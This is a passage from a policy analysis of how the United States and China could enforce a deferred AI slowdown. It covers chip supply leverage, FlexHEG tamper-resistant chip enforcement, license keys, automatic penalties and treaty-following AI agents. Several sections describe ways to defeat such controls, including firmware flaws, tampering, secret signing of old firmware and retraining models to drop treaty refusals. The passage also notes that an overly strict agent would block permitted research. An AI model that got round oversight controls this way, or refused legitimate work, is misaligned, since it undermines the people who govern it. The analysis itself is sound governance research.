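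Competition in AI could upset this balance. If slowing down a compliant rival became worth 15, the supplier would gain by cutting it off whether or not the rival complied, so the rival would lose nothing extra by reneging. If the supplier lost 50 by cutting the rival off, it would not do so even after a breach. Schelling pointed out that parties who expect to bargain repeatedly have another reason to stand firm, because giving way once makes their later threats less believable. Patell and Guest warn that this incentive may fail against a state with powerful AI, which might outgrow the international system and care less about future dealings with others.

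The harm also lasts only until the state finds a replacement. Suppose a state loses 10 a month without a service, and a replacement takes 12 months to build. The total loss is 120, twice the 60 that an insincere state gains by reneging. If the state has stockpiled six months of spare parts, the loss falls to 60. If it also started building the replacement three months before reneging, the loss falls to 30. A breakout that took five months would succeed before the spare parts ran out.

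A rival might notice such preparations but would find them hard to interpret, because a government that feared an unjustified cut-off would also build up stocks. The obligations begin when AI can do half of all AI research. AI that capable can probably also help engineers design substitutes for foreign machines and software, so the dependence may also weaken just as the obligations take effect.

### What the United States and China could withhold

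The table compares the links that the two countries already have with some that they could build.

| Link | Who can cut it off | When the loss begins | Who depends on whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines and their servicing | The Dutch, Japanese and American governments | Over months, as parts wear out | China on the United States and its allies |
| New AI chips | Mainly the American government | Over months, because chips already delivered keep working | China on the United States and its allies |
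| Rented computing power | The operator, or a government with authority over it | Within hours | The tenant on the operator |
| A jointly run data center | Either partner, if each controls an essential part | Within minutes | Each on the other |
| Shared electricity | The exporting country | At once, unless the user has generators | The importer on the exporter |

Chip factories need foreign engineers and spare parts to keep their machines working. The United States cannot withhold all of these alone, because the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japanese companies make other essential tools. In October 2022, American suppliers pulled their engineers out of the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC within days of new export rules. YMTC stayed in business and relied more on Chinese toolmakers. Cutting off machines would limit how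 many chips China could make in later years but would do little against a breakout that used chips China already had.

Ending sales of new chips has a similar delay, and smuggling weakens the measure further. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Suppliers can still stop official shipments quickly. According to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia recently told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order.

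Rented computing power would make a better hostage than chips that a state owns, because the operator can lock out a tenant in the middle of a training run. But the Commerce Department's November rule already limits such rentals, and the United States cannot punish China for reneging by withdrawing access it has already taken away. Washington would first have to restore some access under an agreement. Even then, only China would be dependent, unless American developers also came to rely on something Chinese.

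China's strongest counterpart to chips is its control of minerals. In April 2025 it began requiring licenses to export several rare earth metals and the magnets made from them, and within about two months shortages had stopped production lines at Ford and Suzuki. Negotiators could pair chips with magnets so that each side has something to lose. A halt in car production might deter a government worried about jobs, but it would not slow a secret AI program, whereas locking a developer out of its computers would directly slow the breakout.

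A jointly run data center could make each side depend on the other. American and Chinese teams might each hold half of the cryptographic keys needed to start a training job, so that either could stop the work by refusing to take part. But the country hosting the center might seize the machines and replace the other team's keys. Technical dependence could make this harder. Leicht observes in *The Future of AI Export Deals* that infrastructure creates switching costs if its contracts require the use of particular models, or if its chips run those models especially well. A state attempting a breakout would ignore the contracts, but its engineers would still need time to adapt its models to other chips.

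Electricity is a less promising option. The United States and China share no grid, so a power link would suit neighboring countries better. Many data centers also have generators that could keep them running if the other side cut the power.

### Throttling trade to get an agreement

The proposal that comes closest to using these links for an AI slowdown relies on American leverage. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to bring about a mutual deal. A year and a half earlier, in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they had recommended that the two countries jointly back the world's best AI laboratory, an approach that would have relied more on shared interests.

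In Williamson's terms, throttling is a credible threat rather than a credible commitment. It might get China to sign, and if the threat remained in place, it might keep China from reneging. But it would not stop the United States from reneging, which a government that had signed under pressure would have particular reason to worry about. To reassure China, the United States would have to let it gain comparable control over something Americans need.

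Many Chinese commentators already distrust American motives. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who see both American calls to slow AI and American refusals to stop it as ways of containing China. They warn that this containment thinking could split the global AI supply chain.

A state that expects others to exploit its dependence will try to end that dependence. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the export controls of October 2022 greatly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* says it is legitimately debatable whether chip controls hold Beijing back or speed it toward self-sufficiency by guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers a captive market. Offering to sell chips may not preserve China's dependence either. ChinaFile's *Chips and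 Soybeans* noted that in September 2025, when Washington was willing to sell some Nvidia chips, China's internet regulator was again telling companies not to buy them.

China has made progress but still depends on foreign technology. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), its largest contract chipmaker, could process the equivalent of about 1.12 million eight-inch wafers a month at the end of September 2026, up about 10 percent from 1.02 million a year earlier, according to Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. The figure covers every kind of chip, so output of AI chips may have grown faster or slower. One Chinese analyst Tao quotes says Huawei's and Cambricon's processors can already handle many inference tasks (running finished models). Another says the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck and expects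 the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last for quite some time, partly because large training clusters cost so much.

Losing access to American chips would hurt a country more if it were breaking a slowdown agreement than if it were honoring it. A country attempting a breakout would need all the training compute it could get, while one keeping its promise would need fewer training chips and could run its existing models on domestic ones.

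How much a cutoff would hurt by 2030 depends heavily on Chinese factories. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms under two American policies. One lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large American cloud companies, and the other strictly enforces limits on rentals and sales and the ban on smuggling.

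| American policy | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised renting | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If American compute is about the same under both policies, strict enforcement leaves Chinese firms with about 70 percent less compute when China's domestic output grows slowly (1 − 5/17), but only 40 percent less when it grows quickly (1 − 3/5). A sudden cut-off in 2030 might do more damage, since the firms would have had less time to adapt. Still, a threat that looked severe at signing could become much weaker within a few years if China's output grew quickly.

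People also disagree about whether Washington needs this leverage. Rhodium Group describes one camp, including Anthropic, that believes the United States can pace its own development only if China slows down too. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people who expect a slower America to lose the AI race misread Beijing's capabilities. If Vagle is right, the United States has more time to offer China a mutual arrangement and less reason to begin with a threat.

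### Spreading nuclear plants among nations

In March 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the State Department released a plan to place atomic energy under international control. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led the committee that produced the plan, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, led its board of consultants. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, an international authority would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Governments could do only safer work, and only under license.

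The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries. Any government could seize the ones on its territory, but other countries would have similar plants on theirs and could respond by making bombs too. A seizure would wreck the agreement without giving the seizing country a decisive lead. The plan therefore worked mainly by reducing what a state could gain from reneging, and what others could lose, rather than by adding a penalty. In the running example, if spreading the plants cut the gain from 60 to 30, a penalty of 30 would be enough to deter a breach.

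The same idea could apply to shared data centers. If two countries pooled 100 units of compute in one country, the host could seize all 100. If each hosted 50, a country that broke the agreement could seize only the 50 on its own territory, leaving its rival with the other 50. But this split keeps the two sides balanced only if the pool contains most of their compute. If the United States kept another 500 units at home and China kept 100, the totals after a breakup would be 550 and 150. The 1946 plan avoided this problem by forbidding national plants, which would be a far greater sacrifice for today's AI powers.

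Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before any control system was set up. In December, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's version by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

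The American offer to disarm was a deferred commitment, and Moscow had the usual reasons to doubt it. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its bomb program while the United States still had a monopoly. In July 1946, during the negotiations, the Americans tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll. Stalin might have rejected any version of the plan, since the Soviet program was well under way and produced a successful test in 1949. Even so, the plan offered the weaker side little protection until the authority had built the dispersed plants that would have balanced the two sides. An AI agreement that began while one country had several times as much compute as the other would have a similar problem.

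### Why the space station outlasted the gas trade

In 2021 Russia supplied more than 40 percent of the gas that the European Union imported. Many of the pipelines led only to Europe, so Russia could not easily sell that gas elsewhere. Each side could badly hurt the other by cutting off the trade, yet Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Its state gas company, Gazprom, then cut deliveries to one European customer after another, and by early September it had stopped all gas through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany.

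Europe paid very high prices that summer but made up for the lost gas, chiefly by importing liquefied gas by ship, buying more from Norway and using less. By 2023 Russian pipeline gas was about 8 percent of its gas imports. The financial harm to Russia came later. Rising prices increased its oil and gas revenue in 2022 even as it sold less gas, and Gazprom did not report a large annual loss until 2023. A leader deciding whether to invade could reasonably have expected the other side to suffer first.

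Cooperation on the International Space Station continued through the same war. The Russian section provides most of the propulsion that keeps the station in orbit, while the American section supplies much of the electricity and houses the gyroscopes that normally control the station's orientation. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted the station. In July 2022, five months after the full invasion, the two space agencies agreed to fly each other's crew members, and Russia later committed to the station until 2028.

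Part of the explanation is that the station could not be divided as the gas market could. Europe could buy from other suppliers one cargo at a time, and Russia could cut off one customer and keep selling to another. Neither space agency could quickly replace the other's half of the station, and withdrawing would have endangered its own astronauts and equipment. The two governments also had little to gain by quarreling over the station, whereas Moscow hoped that withholding gas would weaken European support for Ukraine.

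However, the station, like the pipelines, failed to prevent the invasion. It survived because neither side was willing to use it as a penalty. A slowdown agreement needs a penalty that the injured side will impose, and a tightly shared data center might not provide one. If both countries ran hospitals and banks on it, Washington might hesitate to shut it down over a suspected training run in China, and Beijing would know that.

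Sharing the equipment for the forbidden activity itself would be more promising. If both countries did most of their advanced training in joint centers, a state that broke out would lose its partner's half of the equipment, as either space agency would if it tried to fly the International Space Station alone. This would work only while neither country had enough compute elsewhere to break out without the centers. Even on the station, American dependence on Russia has weakened. NASA relied on Russian rockets to carry its astronauts from 2011 until SpaceX began flying them in 2020, and American cargo ships have since raised the station's orbit.

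## Installing enforcement in chips before the trigger

A shared data center restrains a state only while it has too little compute elsewhere to break out. A limit built into the chips would go wherever the chips went, even into a facility no inspector knew about. Custody and cut-offs penalize a breach, but a chip that cannot carry out a forbidden training run comes close to foreclosure, which means making a breach impossible.

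The most detailed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a secure component that checks or enforces agreed rules on an AI chip. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a three-part study of the idea, published in 2025. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) described an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. They did not intend the prototype to meet all of their security requirements, and expected the remaining research and development to take several years.

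### How a FlexHEG would work

A manufacturer would seal the AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate computer called the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could read, encrypt or block it. The design would be open source so any government could check it for hidden functions.

The agreed rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, the low-level software that runs it. The processor accepts new firmware only if the parties who control the rules have signed it cryptographically. Each party signs with a secret key, and the processor can check the signature without having the key. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring signatures from any *k* of *n* authorized parties, such as five of seven.

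Checking a rule usually takes many chips working together. Suppose the agreement limits any training run to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach the limit in about 29 days, but each chip would have performed only 10²¹ of them. The guarantee processors therefore have to exchange counts in messages that nobody else can forge, and add them up. They can then certify that the run stayed below the limit without revealing the exact total or anything else about the model. If the processors also enforce the rule, they stop the run when it reaches the limit.

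Sensors in the enclosure detect tampering. If someone breaks in, the device erases its secret keys and can no longer certify anything. It can also blow microscopic fuses on the AI chip so that the chip never works again. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, this mechanism would be entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

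Whether a chip must disable itself when someone tampers with it depends on what the state has promised. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider it enough for verification that the enclosure shows signs of tampering, because a state that wants to cheat secretly cannot risk leaving marks on thousands of chips. Those marks would not deter a state that has decided to break its promise openly, so a promise about future use needs an enclosure that disables the chip before anyone can get around the rules.

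Finally, the firmware expires, perhaps every three months, and the chip stops working until its owner installs a new version. Without an expiry date, a state could keep its chips on an old version with looser rules. The parties can change the interval through the updates.

All this costs money and reduces performance somewhat. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent would be tolerable in typical cases, 5 percent if regulations require the device, and 20 percent if senior leaders strongly support it. If costs rose by the same percentage in both states, neither would lose ground to the other, though both might lose some to countries outside the agreement.

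### Using the device to verify or to enforce

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* contrasts agreements that use the device only for verification with agreements that let it enforce rules. Under a verification agreement, owners can run whatever they like on their chips. They share certified statements about what they ran, and other states retaliate if the statements reveal a breach or stop coming. This still relies on tying hands, so the penalty must be large enough and someone must be willing to impose it. Under an enforcement agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and no state can change the rules on its own.

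Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification would probably be more stable than enforcement, although enforcement looks safer. If one state breaks a verification agreement, the other can start racing as soon as it finds out. But if a state finds a way around enforced rules, its rival's chips remain locked, and the cheater can build a lead while the rival works out how to free them.

Their model measures everything against a kept agreement, which has a value of 1. Winning the AI race is worth *W*, the race carries a probability *d* of a catastrophe worth nothing to either side, and the state that defects first wins with probability *p*. Losing is also worth nothing. Defecting pays only if

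*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* > 1.

With *W* at 1.5 and *d* at 10 percent, a state would need a better than 74 percent chance of winning to gain from defecting. If quick detection under a verification agreement holds *p* to 60 percent, defecting is worth 0.81, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement, so the state keeps it. If a way around enforced rules raised *p* to 85 percent, defecting would be worth 1.15. The result depends heavily on *W*. If winning is worth twice as much as a kept agreement, a state would gain from defecting with a 56 percent chance of winning, and even good verification might not keep *p* below that.

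The comparison leaves out how hard it is to defect. Under verification, any government can defect the day it changes its mind, but under enforcement it first needs a way around the device. A newly elected government without one has to comply even if it would rather not, so enforcement is a better answer to the type shift problem. In the earlier game, where being cheated meant a loss of 100 and conflict a loss of 20, a rival could accept up to a 20 percent chance of being cheated. It could therefore sign if it thought there was a 10 percent chance that the other side had found a way around the device. Being locked while the other side raced might raise the loss from 100 to 150, but the limit would then be about 13 percent, so the rival could still sign.

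Faster AI progress after the trigger fires also strengthens the case for enforcement. Aarne and Petrie accept that enforced rules would be more stable if a short breach could bring a decisive advantage before anyone could respond, but in 2025 they did not find it plausible that this could happen within hours. If AI does 80 percent of research, the idealized formula gives five months of ordinary progress for each month of undetected cheating, so a response that is fast enough today could then be too slow.

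Verification agreements also leave every chip able to do forbidden work. If such an agreement collapsed, both states could redirect all of their compute to it immediately. Enforcement devices in the chips would slow this shift, since a state would have to defeat them or make new chips without them. Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise in which the chips block a few clearly dangerous kinds of training, while states verify compliance with rules too complicated for a chip to apply.

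### Loading dormant rules and holding the keys

The two states could load the slowdown rule into their chips years before the trigger, the point when AI does half of all AI research, and leave it dormant until someone signals the chips that this point has been reached. The signal has to come from outside because a guarantee processor can count operations but cannot measure AI's share of research, which depends on what people and machines do across whole laboratories.

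A signed message could activate the rule, but a state that wants to renege could block it by withholding its signature if both states must sign, or by keeping the message from reaching its chips if its rival's signature is enough. The alternative is to slow the chips by default and lift the limit only while they keep receiving certificates, signed by the keyholders, that the trigger has not fired. The table compares the methods when both states must sign.

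| | Rule stays dormant until both states sign an activation | Rule takes effect unless both states sign a renewal |
|---|---|---|
| One state refuses to sign | The slowdown never starts | The slowdown starts, perhaps too early |
| One state blocks messages to its own chips | Its chips remain unrestricted | Its chips become restricted |
| The states cannot agree whether the trigger has fired | Both continue at full speed | Both slow down |

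The default slowdown is much harder to escape, but it gives each state a veto over the other's AI development from the day the chips go into service. Aarne and Petrie warn that a party could use this veto to extract concessions. The danger is greatest if that party has already found a way around the device, because it could then disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign.

A third keyholder would reduce this danger. Suppose that Washington, Beijing and a technical panel each hold one key, and that any two can renew. If the trigger fires and only one government wants to continue, the panel and the other government refuse, so it cannot renew. If one government refuses without good reason, the panel and the other government can renew without it. The panel therefore decides whenever the governments disagree, and it would face the pressure that Schelling expected on any outsider who can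 release someone from a commitment. A larger panel with several keys would be harder to pressure but slower to agree.

Secret signatures are another risk. If a minority of keyholders can extend old firmware, one of them might publicly approve a strict update and secretly extend the old, permissive version for its own data centers. Aarne and Petrie propose requiring more signatures and having chips prove which version they are running. They also suggest keeping each party's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, which could make it impossible to approve two conflicting versions.

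If certificates last three months and the trigger fires the day after a renewal, the chips stay unrestricted for almost three months, more than half of a five-month breakout. Two-week certificates would remove most of that delay, but a quarrel or a technical failure would then halt large training runs on both sides within two weeks. The parties could start with long certificates and shorten them as measurements approached the threshold.

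Expired firmware could fall back to a baseline that permits small clusters and approved work, such as running existing models in hospitals, instead of shutting everything down. Aarne and Petrie think such a baseline would be technically very challenging in early versions. It would be valuable, though, because governments would be much more willing to let certificates lapse if only the training of new models stopped.

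Loading the rules early also lets rivals observe compliance before the trigger, which they otherwise could not do under a deferred agreement. A state that stopped installing updates or could not account for some of its chips would reveal a problem while its rival was still free to develop AI at full speed.

### Location checks, expiring licenses and remote disabling

Simpler measures could arrive sooner. One is a location check that times how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond, round trip, must be within about 100 kilometers of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive earlier.

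Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, already has a tool of this kind called Fleet Intelligence. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-center chips and that it would require "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI computing, to use the tool if they are based outside the United States. The tool infers location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) noted that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and that CSET puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best. A check that accurate can detect a chip moving from Singapore to Shanghai, but not to a hidden site across town. It also can't show what the chip is computing.

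A chip with an expiring license stops working unless someone renews the license. Petrie and Aarne think modified firmware might add such licenses to existing chips, and that auditors could make renewal depend on evidence of compliance. Chip designers would have to help, because chips with secure boot accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Firmware also gives weaker protection against physical attack than a purpose-built enclosure.

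Whoever issues a chip's licenses can disable it remotely by not renewing them. Aarne and Petrie see a use for this when a state claims to have lost chips, because refusing new licenses would make the chips useless to anyone who had secretly kept them. To prevent abuse, they suggest that a license from any one of several major states could be enough, so that disabling a chip would require all of them to refuse. That protects owners well, but it would not restrain those states, which could license their own chips. To hold a state to a promised slowdown, its chips have to require at least one license signature from outside that state.

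| Measure | Use in a slowdown | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Revealing that registered chips have moved | In use on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips |
| Expiring licenses | Stopping chips when nobody renews their permission | A proposal that existing firmware might support |
| Remote disabling | Shutting down chips after a breach | Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips had no kill switch |
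| FlexHEG | Checking or blocking particular training runs | Design studies and prototype work |

Congress is close to requiring some of the simpler measures. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking advanced AI chips sent overseas, either by location or through inventory checks. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3, 2026, to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve the plan. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but it has not yet passed this one.

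The industry has questioned whether the tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

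The Chip Security Act may end up requiring little technology. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examined the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism, and periodic on-site audits would count as one. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, objects that owners could move incriminating equipment before an audit they expected.

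The act's larger limitation for a slowdown agreement is that it covers chips in foreign countries and aims to catch smuggling. Beijing would learn nothing from it about chips in American data centers, and it would not limit what anyone trains. It could still help create a record of where chips are and give manufacturers some practice at securing them.

### Why China might reject an American device

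Chinese officials have already objected to suspected controls in American chips. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. A backdoor is a hidden way to reach or control a device. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no evidence that they did.

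The accusation may have served China's drive for self-reliance, but the fear behind it was reasonable, because a foreign government that can switch off a country's chips after a breach can do so just as easily in a trade dispute. Nvidia's new tracking requirement and the Chip Security Act will probably make China more suspicious of any security component from the United States, even one that would bind both countries equally.

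The FlexHEG design addresses part of this concern. Petrie and colleagues say it would never send information home without the owner's permission and review, and should be able to run on a network with no outside connection. But publishing a design does not prove it free of deliberate weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards, and note that similar flaws might be even harder to spot in a physical enclosure.

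They suggest that rivals could design the device together and make each other justify every choice. If they cannot work together, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the chip would run only when the outputs matched. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless without a matching one in the other. Each side could also build one of two nested enclosures. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, this might raise the extra cost of a chip from 5 percent to 10 percent, which is modest compared with the harm of distrusting the device.

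Both states would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a manufacturer slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the probability that the sample included at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. With 5,000, it would exceed 99 percent. A breakout would need many thousands of chips, so even light sampling would make this kind of cheating risky, provided the examiners could recognize a compromised device.

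A finished device would still have to resist tampering by a government with its own laboratories and unlimited time. Aarne and Petrie do not expect early enclosures to be perfectly tamper-proof, so inspectors would have to check some chips in person. Physical tampering is slow because it has to be repeated on each chip. A firmware flaw is more dangerous because finding one might let the government disable enforcement on a very large number of chips at once. AI that can do half of all AI research may also be good at finding such flaws, so the devices could face the strongest attacks just as the slowdown begins.

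### How long unprotected chips would remain

Even a perfect device has no effect on chips that lack it. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI chips when the rollout begins, the stock doubles every year, and every new chip carries the device.

| Years after rollout begins | Total stock | With the device | Without it | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
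| 2 | 400 | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| 3 | 800 | 700 | 100 | 12.5% |

The unprotected share falls quickly, but the world still has as much unprotected compute as when the rollout began. If one new chip in ten escaped the requirement, the unprotected stock would grow to 170 and make up about 21 percent of all compute after three years.

Whether 100 units are dangerous depends on what a forbidden training run needs. Suppose a leading run in the third year takes 5 percent of the world's chips, or 40 units, for three months. If the old chips were as fast as the new ones, a state that had kept 30 of the old units could do the same work in four months, so the device would have delayed it by one month.

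Old chips become less useful for frontier development because the frontier keeps advancing. Petrie and Aarne cite an investigation by the research institute Epoch AI suggesting that a generation of chips stops being useful for this purpose 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. A slowdown would stop that advance, so old chips would remain useful for longer. If countries also stopped adding chips, the unprotected share would stay at its level when the trigger fired.

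Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the device to all leading chip designs before the rollout could begin. Including the time for new chips to displace old ones, the process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, so manufacturers that started at the end of 2026 would finish between 2030 and 2034. Each year of delay doubles the number of chips that will never have the device built in. After a two-year design period, the rollout in the table would begin with 400 unprotected units instead of 100.

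If AI does half of all research within the next year or two, which is within METR's range of estimates, fully integrated devices will arrive too late. Retrofits could be quicker. Technicians might replace an existing part, such as the card that connects a chip to its network, with one that contains a guarantee processor. An attacker could separate a retrofitted part from the chip more easily, but technicians could also install it in the chips of countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest products.

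Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips based on manufacturers' records, followed by recalls and retrofits. They expect good coverage because relatively few companies own most of the chips, but they doubt anyone could prove that no secret government data center exists. In the example, retrofitting 60 of the 100 old units would cut the unprotected share in the third year from 12.5 to 5 percent, but the remaining 40 would still be enough for one leading run. They think ordinary gaming chips could be exempt, because intelligence agencies would probably notice a state gathering enough of them to matter.

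China would have to install the device in its own chips as well. One of the bills now attached to the defense bill would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If China buys fewer American chips, American manufacturers could equip less of its compute with the device, and the agreement would depend more on oversight of Chinese factories. Either country could leave the agreement by going back to making chips without the device. That would take time and might be visible, so the other country might get some warning.

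### Penalties that apply themselves

Chips could also penalize a breach that they had failed to block. Under automatic degradation, a violator's own assets would lose some of their function without anyone having to decide on it. For example, chips might slow down whenever a state stopped supplying evidence of compliance. The penalty would apply by default, as with the UN sanctions in the 2015 Iran deal, so it would not depend on a custodian who fears retaliation or a supplier who does not want to lose a customer.

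The danger of automatic enforcement is that a false alarm triggers the penalty without human review. If a daily check wrongly reports a breach one time in a thousand, a state that keeps its promise has a 52 percent chance of at least one false alarm over a two-year slowdown (730 checks). If the check also catches 90 percent of real breaches and one state in ten cheats, only about one in six of the states that set off an alarm will have cheated.

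Under the earlier formula for penalties that sometimes fall on the innocent, *V*/(*q* − *f*), deterring a gain of 60 would then require a penalty of 60/(0.90 − 0.52), or 158. A sincere state would expect to lose 82 through error, far more than the 20 it would lose in a conflict, and would refuse to sign. If the check were wrong only once in 100,000 times, the necessary penalty would be 67 and the expected loss less than 1. Petrie and Aarne list rare false positives among their design goals, but this calculation suggests that the tolerable rate is extremely low when nobody reviews the result.

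Gradual penalties are more forgiving because they give a panel time to correct a mistaken alarm. Suppose that after an alarm the chips lose 2 percent of their remaining speed each day. If the panel finds the mistake and restores full speed after ten days, the owner has lost less than one day of computing. A state planning a five-month breakout, however, knows that if it ignores the alarm it will get only about 48 days' worth of computing out of 150.

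A rival might still try to trigger enforcement on purpose. Each side would therefore want the right to appeal and a way to test the mechanism in advance, much as the military tests the locks that stop a crew from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The penalty also applies only to chips with the mechanism installed, so a state with a large stock of chips without it could carry on while other states slowed down.

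### AI systems that follow treaties

A state could also build the restraint into its AI systems. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose AI agents that would follow a designated treaty and refuse actions that would breach it. Under a slowdown agreement, the agents that help write code and run experiments would stop helping with forbidden training.

If the AI agents refused to take part in a breakout, people would have to do all the research, and it would return to its old speed. Refusal might therefore hinder a breakout more as AI takes over more of the research. By the idealized formula, a breakout that would have taken three months with AI doing 80 percent of the work would take fifteen months without it.

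But a state that holds its models' weights can retrain them to remove the refusals. It could also go back to a copy from before the treaty, or build a successor that was never trained to follow it. A treaty-following agent might decline to help build such a successor, but human engineers could do the work, and a small unrestricted model might be enough to get them started.

The restraint might also weaken by accident. If each new generation of models had a 95 percent chance of inheriting it intact, it would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten generations. AI-driven research could produce ten generations quickly, and testing might not reveal whether a model would still refuse when its government really wanted a breakout.

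Agents would also have to interpret the treaty. Lawyers can argue for years over whether fine-tuning an existing model counts as training a new one, but an agent would have to decide during the job. An agent that was too strict would block permitted research, and a government could find wording that got around one that was too lenient. The two states could agree on test cases in advance, though each would know the answers and could train a model to pass them.

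A rival would also need to know which models the state was running. FlexHEG devices could partly assure it by allowing only approved models to run on the chips, so a retrained copy or an unapproved successor would not start. Whether this rule bound successor models would depend on the same signatures, enclosures and count of unprotected chips as any other rule the devices enforce.

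## Opening AI programs to rivals early

Early transparency would give each state something to check before the trigger fires. Each would open parts of its AI program years before either had to slow down, and keep them open afterward. Inspectors could start with existing chips and buildings, whereas built-in enforcement has to wait for new hardware.

A state that opens its AI program to rivals early mainly gives up secrets, which it cannot get back. A custodian can return chips to their owner, but a rival that has studied a list of data centers will still know where they are after the agreement ends.

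### What a state could open and what it would lose

| What the state opens | What it may lose | Whether it can take this back |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | The rival learns how much computing power it has | No, but the count goes out of date as the state adds chips |
| Data center sites | The rival learns where to aim sabotage or missiles | No, unless the state moves the chips |
| Records of large training runs | Methods that help the rival catch up | No, once the rival has read them |
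| Measures of how much research AI does | The size of its lead, and hints about how it got there | No, though old figures lose their value within months |
| Resident evaluators | Anything they see or overhear, including unrelated secrets | It can expel them, but they keep what they have learned |
| Protected channels for whistleblowers | Secrets that employees reveal beyond the breach itself | It can close the channels but cannot undo earlier reports |

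A chip inventory gives away less than a government might fear, because outsiders already know much of it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers gave locations for only 15 percent of the chips. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, but a full list of sites would probably still reveal much more than a total chip count. After the drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026, both governments would be reluctant to hand over such a list.

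Resident evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company and examine its models and research as they develop. They may be the most useful item in the table, because the two states need to know AI's share of research to tell whether the trigger has been met, and they can't learn that by counting chips. Anthropic has proposed American rules that would require developers of the most capable models to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. According to The Decoder, a rating and assignment system would prevent companies from picking the most lenient evaluator.

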